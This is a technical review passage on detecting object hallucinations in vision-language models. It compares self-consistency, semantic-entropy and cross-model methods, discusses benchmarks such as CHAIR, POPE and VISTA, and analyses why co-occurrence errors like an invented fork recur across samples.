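For a yes-or-no check, the AUROC is the average of the share of false sentences rejected and the share of true ones kept. That makes 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for LLaVA. With GPT-4o, false sentences were so rare that about 49 of every 50 rejected sentences were true. (The figures published for MiniCPM-V's check are identical to those for another comparison in the paper, so they are probably a copying error.)

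Omissions would explain many of the wrongly rejected sentences. GPT-4o's captions left out 22% of the traffic objects labeled in the dataset, and LLaVA's left out 44%. A caption that leaves out a real cyclist will often provide no support for a sentence about that cyclist. The false sentences that were accepted may have the opposite cause, at least for LLaVA, which added fire hydrants and parking meters to so many scenes that its captions could support one another's errors.

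### Long answers against short ones

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, check each object in a caption with a direct question. A vision-language model writes a detailed caption, a program extracts the objects, and the same model answers a question such as "Is there a knife in the image?" for each one. If the answer is "no", it contradicts the caption, and the object is likely a hallucination.

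They checked 100 of these short questions per model by hand, including questions about attributes and about relations between objects. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answers were correct this often:

| Answer | Object exists | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 94% | 80% | 77% |
| "Yes" | 97% | 82% | 74% |

With 100 questions spread over six cells, some of these percentages must come from very few cases. They also don't show what share of hallucinated objects the question catches, but the paper's results on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, give some idea. AMBER's existence questions all ask about absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "no" to 71.5% of them, so it accepted more than a quarter of the absent objects. The newer LLaVA-NeXT accepted about a fifth.

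These results are compatible with "yes" answers being right 97% of the time. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that about 15% of the object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions were hallucinated, so of 100 mentions, 85 are real and 15 are false. If the model answers "yes" to all the real ones and to 28.5% of the false ones, it gives 89 "yes" answers and 95% of them are right, but it still misses four of the 15 errors. The true number of missed errors is probably higher, because the model has already put these false objects into a caption once, which it has not done with AMBER's absent objects.

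Han and colleagues used the contradictions to train the models rather than to build a detector. The model wrote three responses for each of 50,000 images and about 18,000 image-question pairs, and training favoured the responses that had drawn fewer "no" answers. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucinated object fell from 53.6% to 4.7%. On AMBER's captions it fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while the share of real objects that the captions covered hardly changed (51.4% to 50.2%). The effect on Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model, was much smaller. Its share fell from 15.1% to 11.5% on Object HalBench and from 26.6% to 25.2% on AMBER.

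The older model's large improvements would be hard to explain if the short answers carried no information. But part of the change may have come from the model becoming more likely to reject any statement, true or false. On AMBER's questions about relations, the trained LLaVA-1.5 rejected 87% of the false statements, up from 60%, but it also rejected many more true ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%.

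When a model denies an object that it has just described, a likely reason is that a short question removes the influence of the caption's earlier sentences. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people, but the count fell to four when they hid the caption's first sentence. They attribute the higher count to the word "several" in that sentence. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) likewise reports more accurate responses when the model assesses each captioned object as a separate statement. If this explanation is right, a method for images should not show the model its own caption while it answers. UniVRSE gives the model only the image and the question, whereas the method of Farquhar and colleagues includes the preceding text.

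### Errors in splitting, and the number of calls

A caption is easy to split into claims when each sentence names one kind of object, as in "There are cars." MiniCPM-V did not keep to that format and often put several objects into one sentence, such as a real vehicle and a nonexistent fire hydrant. Such a sentence is neither right nor wrong as a whole, so Mahawatta Dona and colleagues discarded all sentences over 50 characters.

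Extracting single words also causes errors. Feng and colleagues found that CHAIR extracted "orange" from "orange juice", "bowl" from "toilet bowl" and "passenger" from a description of seats for passengers. Language models should avoid most of these mistakes, but they can still lose context that a claim needs. If a caption describes two women and then adds "she is holding an umbrella", the claim can't be checked without knowing which woman "she" refers to. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of caption errors, acknowledges a similar weakness in its protocol, which scores each sentence as if it stood alone.

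Claims can also depend on one another. "The woman has a red umbrella" splits into a claim that there is an umbrella and a claim that it is red. Asking what colour the umbrella is presupposes that there is one, and a model may answer "red" every time even when there is none, which gives the colour claim an entropy of zero. To prevent this, a method has to check existence first and drop the dependent claims if that check fails.

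The cost varies enormously. For a caption with twelve claims, each in its own sentence, the methods need roughly this much work beyond the caption itself:

| Method | Runs on the image | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of whole captions | 10 captions | Up to 90 comparisons |
| BetterCheck | 2 captions | 24 checks of a sentence against a caption |
| *SelfCheckGPT*, with 20 further versions | 20 captions | 240 checks |
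| One yes-or-no question per claim | 12 short answers | 1 split |
| Farquhar and colleagues' method, applied to an image | 216 short answers | 1 split, 24 calls to write questions, then the clustering |
| UniVRSE | 240 short answers | 1 split, up to 12 calls to write questions, then the clustering |

A short answer takes far less computation than a caption, and software can process the image once and reuse the result for every question. UniVRSE benefits less from this reuse because it alters the image between runs. Even so, asking a single direct question per claim takes about a twentieth as much computation as either of the last two methods. No study discussed here compares them on the same captions, so it is unknown whether the extra answers are worth the added computation.

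Kossen and colleagues avoid sampling, at least for text, with a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether the semantic entropy of its answers would be high. The classifier adds almost no computation to a single answer, but it is less accurate than sampling, and they tested it on answers of at most one sentence.

### False objects tend to come late

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) divided each object's position by the length of the description and found that hallucinated objects were concentrated near the end. It suggests that a caption starts out close to the image and that earlier mistakes then lead to further ones. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed hallucinated objects from a caption's second sentence and let the model continue.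 The later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones, which supports this explanation.

Some of the pattern comes from the labels. Feng and colleagues found that objects mentioned later in a caption tend to be smaller, and people who write reference descriptions often leave out small things. They checked the hallucinations that CHAIR flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 photographs and judged over 55% of the flags unjustified. The problem was worst in detailed captions. The result of removing early errors is harder to explain by the labels, so the tendency is probably real but weaker than the raw counts suggest.

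Agreement between samples seems to work worst late in a long caption. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) reports that neither a confidence score nor a consistency score could detect hallucinated objects after about the 192nd token. This may be because captions of the same picture tend to start with the same prominent things and then diverge, so other captions omit a real object that comes late and give it as little support as an invented one.

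An object's position and repetition in a caption also predict hallucination well without any other input. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a small network to detect hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions. Given only an object's position, how many times the caption repeats it, and whether this is the first mention, the network reached an AUROC of 0.817. Adding the model's attention and output scores raised this to 0.935. The labels came from CHAIR, so both figures partly reflect skill at predicting CHAIR's mistakes. Still, a claim-level score that uses hundreds of samples should at least beat the baseline built on position and repetition, which requires no sampling.

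An analysis of attention in LLaVA-1.5 shows how an object's position in the caption can mislead researchers. On average, the model attended more to the image when naming real objects than when naming hallucinated ones, so low attention looked like a good warning sign of hallucination. But at most positions in the caption, attention to the image was at least as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones. The average was higher for real objects only because attention to the image fades as a caption goes on, and real objects tend to come earlier.

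An agreement score could mislead in the same way, since support from other captions probably weakens too. Comparing true and false claims that appear at about the same point in their captions would test this. The comparison requires long captions with a reliable label for every claim, which have been scarce. According to *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), most existing datasets that mark hallucinated words contain short descriptions from narrow domains.

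## Do hallucinations from object co-occurrence repeat in every sample?

In the invented bus-stop example, the model confirmed a litter bin in nine answers out of ten although the picture had none. Bus stops often have bins, so this would be a co-occurrence hallucination, an absent object that a model reports because it usually appears with objects that are present. If the association is strong enough, every sample will contain the false object, and its agreement score will be as high as a real object's. How often this happens is uncertain, because no study discussed here counts how often a false object recurs across many captions of one picture or many answers to the same yes-or-no question. Indirect evidence suggests that some of these errors recur in nearly every sample, while many others don't.

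### Why a plate brings a fork

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture that a captioning system described as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. An image classifier given only the picture predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model given only the caption's earlier words ranked "fork" first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl".

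The model learns the association by predicting training captions, which often mention a fork when they mention a plate. The association becomes part of its language prior, so it would favour "fork" after "a plate of food and a" even without a picture. The visual evidence has to outweigh this prior, which is hard when the object is small and could be half hidden under a napkin.

The caption's earlier words strengthen the expectation. *AutoHallusion* (2024) includes an image of a kitchen with the bar stools edited out. LLaVA-1.6 correctly answered that there were no stools, but it answered that there were when a description of the scene came before the question. GPT-4V reported stools with or without the description.

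Whether the error repeats depends on how far the expectation outweighs what the model sees. Suppose the words so far make a fork three times as likely as no fork, and the picture counts against it by a factor of two. Multiplying the odds gives 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60, and ten captions would then all mention the fork only 0.6% of the time. If the picture is too dark to count either way, the probability is 0.75, and all ten mention it 6% of the time. For the fork to appear in all ten captions more often than not, its probability has to be above about 0.93. (A neural network doesn't literally multiply odds, but the same trade-off applies.)

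Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, looked for the language prior in LLaVA-1.5's answers about whether an object is in a picture. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the model's output probabilities with those its language model gave without the picture. The divergence was 0.11 for wrong answers and 0.28 for right ones, so the wrong answers were closer to what the text alone would produce.

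They also conclude that the vision encoder is mostly not to blame, because it correctly classified the object as present or absent in 83% of the cases that LLaVA got wrong. The published figures don't support this for invented objects. Together, the accuracy, precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of those cases, so LLaVA's usual mistake was to answer that a real object was absent. In the cases where the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time.

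### The founding evidence

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which checks captions for hallucinations of 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The systems they tested hallucinated an object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions. The most common hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top", and hallucinated laptops tended to appear with cats.

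To find the cause, they measured whether a system's errors resembled those of a model that sees only the image or only the text. Image consistency is the probability that an image classifier gives to the false object. Language consistency is $1/R$, where $R$ is the word's rank in the predictions of a language model that sees only the preceding words. "Fork" scores 1 in first place and would score 0.25 in fourth. They applied both measures to five versions of one captioning system, made by removing components step by step. Errors were closer to the language model's in the versions that hallucinated more, and closer to the classifier's in those that hallucinated less.

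Results on a different test set support the same explanation. Hallucinations became more common in three of the four systems tested when no object pair appeared in both the training and test captions. In one system, the share of captions with hallucinations rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The fourth system used an object detector that had already been trained on images from the test set.

Hallucinated objects also affected the words that followed. Rohrbach and colleagues made a version of one system that could not name absent objects. Its captions matched the original's up to the first hallucination, after which the words differed 47.3% of the time. One hallucinated object could lead to another, such as a cat followed by a chair.

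*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* brought the question to the newer generation of models in 2023. It scores a caption by how strongly its false objects are associated with the other objects it mentions:

$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{i \in H}\;\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i| + |S_j|}$$

$H$ is the set of hallucinated objects, $j$ runs over the other objects in the caption, and $S_i$ is the set of descriptions that mention object $i$. If 400 descriptions mention a plate, 200 mention a fork and 150 mention both, the pair contributes 150/600, or 0.25. A pair contributes at most 0.5, which happens when the two objects always appear together.

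Captions with hallucinations tended to score higher, but two problems with the score weaken this evidence. As written, the formula gives zero to any caption without a false object, so scoring accurate captions for the comparison requires a different version of it. The sum also grows with the number of objects a caption mentions.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It chooses the absent objects in three ways. The random setting picks them at random, the popular setting picks the ones most common in the whole dataset, and the adversarial setting picks the ones that most often appear with the objects in the picture. For a photograph of a plate of food with no fork, an adversarial question might ask whether there is a fork.

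*BEAF* (2024) points out that if two objects always appear together, a correct "yes" to an adversarial question about an ordinary photograph doesn't show whether the model saw the second object or inferred it from the first. *BEAF* therefore removes objects from images and compares a model's answers before and after.

### Where these errors stand in recent models

False objects have become rare in ordinary descriptions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds very few hallucinations in descriptions by models built on large language models, compared with earlier captioning systems. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe POPE as increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score too high to be told apart.

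The errors recur when someone edits the picture to break up a familiar combination of objects. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models the same yes-or-no question about a photograph and an edited version for which the correct answer was the opposite. The middle column below is calculated from their reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers. It covers all their edits, including some that test confusion between similar-looking objects.

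| Model | Both versions right, co-occurrence edits | "Yes" when the answer was no, all edits | Same answer to both versions, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 29% | 69% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 20% | 26% |
| GLM-4.5 | 83% | 9% | 14% |

The newer models do much better than LLaVA-1.5, but most of them still accept between a fifth and a third of the false statements. He et al. used temperature 0, so the last column measures how often an answer stays the same when the picture changes, not how often it would stay the same if resampled.

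ReactBench has a harder test, in which an editor removes one of two things that often appear together. Open models from the Qwen and InternVL families answered 33% to 65% of these questions correctly. However, the questions are often leading. One asks what the wheels are made of on a skateboard whose wheels have been removed, and offers "There are no wheels" as the last option. The low scores therefore partly measure how easily a model accepts a false premise.

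Wheels are also part of a skateboard, so their presence is more predictable than that of a fork beside a plate. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from each of 118 images and asked ten models whether it was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The share of correct answers ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although every model recognised the part at least 93% of the time in the unedited images.

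Guo and colleagues argue that modern models handle weaker associations, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, more easily because a bathroom without a toothbrush is plausible. They tested two recent models on an existing benchmark of such cases and found much higher accuracy than on their own benchmark. By that reasoning, a current model should invent a fork much less often than an aeroplane engine. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

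### Do the same objects come back?

The closest thing to a direct test is in an appendix to *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models* (Chang, Jing and colleagues, 2024). Chang and colleagues asked three models POPE questions ten times each and checked the answers for errors with their own system. A question counted as failed if the system found an error in all ten answers. Accuracy under this rule was 79% for InstructBLIP, 72% for LLaVA and 51% for VisualGLM, so up to 21%, 28% and 49% of the questions had all ten answers flagged. They conclude that a model easily repeats the same hallucination about the same image.

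The result provides little evidence about co-occurrence because the questions came from POPE's random setting, where the absent objects had no special link to the picture. The errors may also include cases where a model denied an object that was present, and the checking system may have flagged some correct answers. VisualGLM answered yes 89% of the time, which suggests that it would have said yes to almost any object. All three models are also several years old.

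Token probabilities suggest that many hallucinations vary between samples. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* measures an object's uncertainty as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Hallucinated objects mostly had high uncertainty, while real ones mostly had low uncertainty. If the model wrote "fork" with a probability of 0.3, it would choose another word about seven times in ten when resampling from that point.

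However, that is the probability of the word at one place in one caption, and a caption has several places where a fork could appear. With five such places and a probability of 0.3 at each, 83% of captions would mention a fork at least once. An object can therefore look uncertain every time the model writes it and still appear in most samples. A real object that the model detects clearly but seldom mentions will look certain when it is written but appear in few samples.

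*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* suggests that when a model describes an object in a caption and then denies that it is there, the model sometimes relied mainly on its language prior while writing the caption. Such errors could still recur in every caption, so asking for ten more captions might not expose them, but a direct question would.

The best evidence for repetition comes from errors about familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures with altered details, such as dogs with five legs and Adidas shoes with four stripes, and asked five models to count those details. All five models counted perfectly in the unaltered versions but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones across seven kinds of picture. About 76% of their answers were the familiar wrong one, such as four legs for the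 dog. A simple classifier given the output of the models' vision encoders was 95% accurate at the leg-counting task, so that output contained the information but the models' answers didn't use it.

Vo and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and the average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as a sign of stability, but it is weak evidence that the answers for individual pictures are stable. If a model had an independent 17% chance of being right on each of 1,400 pictures in every run, its average accuracy would still have a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

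The leg counts are stronger evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right and the five models averaged 2%. Even if the right answers were spread evenly over the pictures, ten samples would contain no right answer about 80% of the time. The samples could then disagree only by giving different wrong numbers, and the familiar number is by far the most likely.

Smaller models' answers vary more on the same kind of picture. The ceiling worked out earlier, applied to Ta and colleagues' results for plain semantic entropy on this benchmark, implies that at most 54% of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers and 60% of Gemma 3's were unanimous. Larger models may well repeat their wrong answers more consistently, since Vo and colleagues found in two model families that the larger versions gave the familiar wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

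Some hallucinated objects also recur across different pictures. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a large collection of real photographs for groups of similar images that make a model report the same absent object. Across three models and 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 such groups, with 950,000 images in total. If an error recurs in different photographs of similar scenes, adding a little noise to the original photograph probably won't remove it.

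Repeated errors matter more than their number suggests, because a detector has to deal with the errors that users see, and those are disproportionately the ones that repeat. Suppose that half of the false objects in a model's captions each appear in 10% of the captions, and the other half each appear in 90%. A false object that a user sees in one caption then has a 90% chance of belonging to the more frequent half. The chance that it appears again in the next caption is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, compared with an average of 50% over all the false objects.

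A direct test would be easy to run with photographs of plates without forks, and similar pairs, once a person has confirmed that the second object is absent. For each picture, the experimenter would sample twenty captions and twenty answers to a direct question, and count how often the model reports the missing object. Absent objects unrelated to the scene would serve as a comparison, and objects of about the same size that are in the picture would show how often the model mentions small things.

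### When agreement favours the fork

Suppose a photograph shows a plate of food and a salt shaker but no fork. A model writes ten captions, which mention these objects with the following (invented) frequencies:

| Object | In the picture? | Captions that mention it | Agreement score | Entropy of mention or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Yes | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fork | No | 9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
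| Salt shaker | Yes | 3 | 0.3 | 0.61 |

The hallucinated fork has a higher agreement score and lower entropy than the real salt shaker. No cut-off can fix this, because any cut-off that keeps the shaker also keeps the fork. A filter that removes objects mentioned in fewer than half of the captions would make a caption with all three objects worse, because it would remove the shaker and raise the share of false objects from one in three to one in two.

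Captions of meals usually mention a fork and leave out a salt shaker, and the model's captions do the same regardless of what the image shows. For both objects, the score therefore measures how typical the object is of meal captions.

Asking the model directly about the salt shaker would help, as it did with the bench at the bus stop. But if the model answers yes nine or ten times out of ten when asked about a fork, the fork would pass the check, as the litter bin did.

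### Erasing the fork, or the plate

Benchmarks such as *BEAF* and ReactBench test whether a model still reports an object after it has been erased from the image. The same method could check a caption that mentions a fork, by telling an image editor to erase the fork and then asking the model again whether there is one. If the fork was real, the edit removes it and the answer should change to no. If there never was a fork, the editor has nothing to erase, and the model keeps reporting one. FESTA uses the same principle when it searches for questions whose correct answer must change.

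The check fails if the model still reports an object after it has been erased, because the object then looks as if it was never there. In Guo and colleagues' results, the ten models still reported strongly expected parts after they were erased in 25% to 56% of the images, so the check would have raised a false alarm about that share of real parts. The rate should be lower for forks, but no one has measured it.

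An editor that can find the fork, or establish that there isn't one, can already detect whether a fork is present. It would be simpler to run an object detector and not generate a second answer.

Erasing the plate instead tests whether the model is only inferring the fork from it. If so, the fork should disappear from the captions too. In the example, the fork might drop from nine captions to two while the salt shaker stays at three. A real fork would stay at about nine. The size of the drop then distinguishes the invented fork from the real objects, which the agreement score could not do.

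Vo and colleagues' work lends this some support. When they removed or replaced the background of their altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. Removing the context weakened the expectation but didn't eliminate it, since the subject itself was still recognisable.

Such edits are difficult in practice. The editor has to know which object led the model to report a fork, and on a laid table the knife, napkin and glass may contribute as well as the plate. Erasing only the plate would then leave the model almost as likely to report a fork. A real fork lying across the plate may be erased with it, which would make a correct report look like a hallucination. Edits can also go wrong, and after human checks He and colleagues kept only about a quarter of their edited candidate images.

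### Asking other models

If a model makes the same error in every sample, comparing its samples can't reveal the error, but comparing them with another model's may. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) used this idea in *VISTA* to audit six vision-language models. They looked for images on which one model keeps giving the same unusual response, rather than for false objects. One example is steering every description of a McDonald's picture towards labour exploitation and health.

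The audit covered 19 topics with ten images and ten prompts each, and every model answered each combination ten times at temperature 0.7. A text model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, grouped the answers of all six models into shared meaning clusters. The suspicion score for one model on one question is

$$S = \underbrace{\tfrac12\left[\left(1-\frac{SE}{\ln 10}\right) + w_{\max}\right]}_{\text{confidence}} \times \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(P, \bar P)}{\ln 2}}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

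where $SE$ is the model's semantic entropy, $w_{\max}$ the share of its answers in its largest cluster, $P$ its distribution over the clusters, and $\bar P$ the average distribution of the other five models. The score is high only for a model that agrees with itself and disagrees with the others. Liao, Deng and Ren flagged scores of 0.6 or more.

They found 142 such cases, 1.2% of the total, and 96% of them had zero semantic entropy. Four people reviewed all 142 and confirmed 137 as real anomalies by majority vote.

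The 96% is partly a product of the formula, which gives higher scores to cases with low entropy. The formula doesn't fully explain it, because a nine-to-one split still has a confidence of 0.88 and would pass the cut-off at the flagged cases' average divergence of 0.72. But the figure can't be used to estimate how many errors have zero entropy. Many of the flagged cases were opinions or refusals to answer, which have no correct answer the way a question about a fork does, and the number of anomalies the audit missed is unknown.

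The formula can still be applied to the fork. Suppose a model answers ten times that there is a fork, so its confidence is 1 and its suspicion score equals its divergence. Each of the other five models gives ten identical answers too. The score then depends on how many of them make the same mistake:

| Other models that also report the fork | Suspicion score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Yes |
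| 1 of 5 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 2 of 5 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 0.49 | No |
| 4 of 5 | 0.33 | No |
| All 5 | 0 | No |

The audit misses an error that most of the models share. If all of them share it, the score is the same as when they all agree on a correct answer. If five models are wrong and one is right, the audit flags the correct one. Liao, Deng and Ren acknowledge this limit and give an example. All six of their models responded somewhat negatively to pictures about government surveillance, and the audit flagged none of them.

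Different models are likely to share co-occurrence errors, because forks accompany plates in all their training data. Tan and colleagues found that a second text model seldom repeated the first one's self-consistent errors, but those errors were about scattered facts, where two models have no common reason to choose the same wrong answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the internal components involved in answers to POPE's adversarial questions in five models with different designs and found the same overall organisation in all of them. That makes shared errors plausible, although models with the same mechanism could still fail on different pictures.

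*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one question set, the models agreed substantially more often than the one-third expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A vision-language Llama and a related text-only Llama chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, checking one model's answer against another's may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

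Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer, so comparing them reveals errors only where they are wrong about different pictures. If two models each accept 20% of absent objects, the second will reject 80% of the absent objects that the first accepts if their errors are independent, and none if their errors coincide completely. In their studies of edited images, He and colleagues and Guo and colleagues put the same questions to many models, so comparing those answers picture by picture could show where real models fall between these extremes.

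An object detector might be a better check than another vision-language model because it makes different kinds of errors. Guo and colleagues ran two detectors on their images. One of them, YOLOE, hardly ever reported an erased part at its standard settings, but it also missed many parts in the unedited images. Used as a check, it would rarely confirm an invented fork, but it would also cast doubt on many real forks by failing to detect them.
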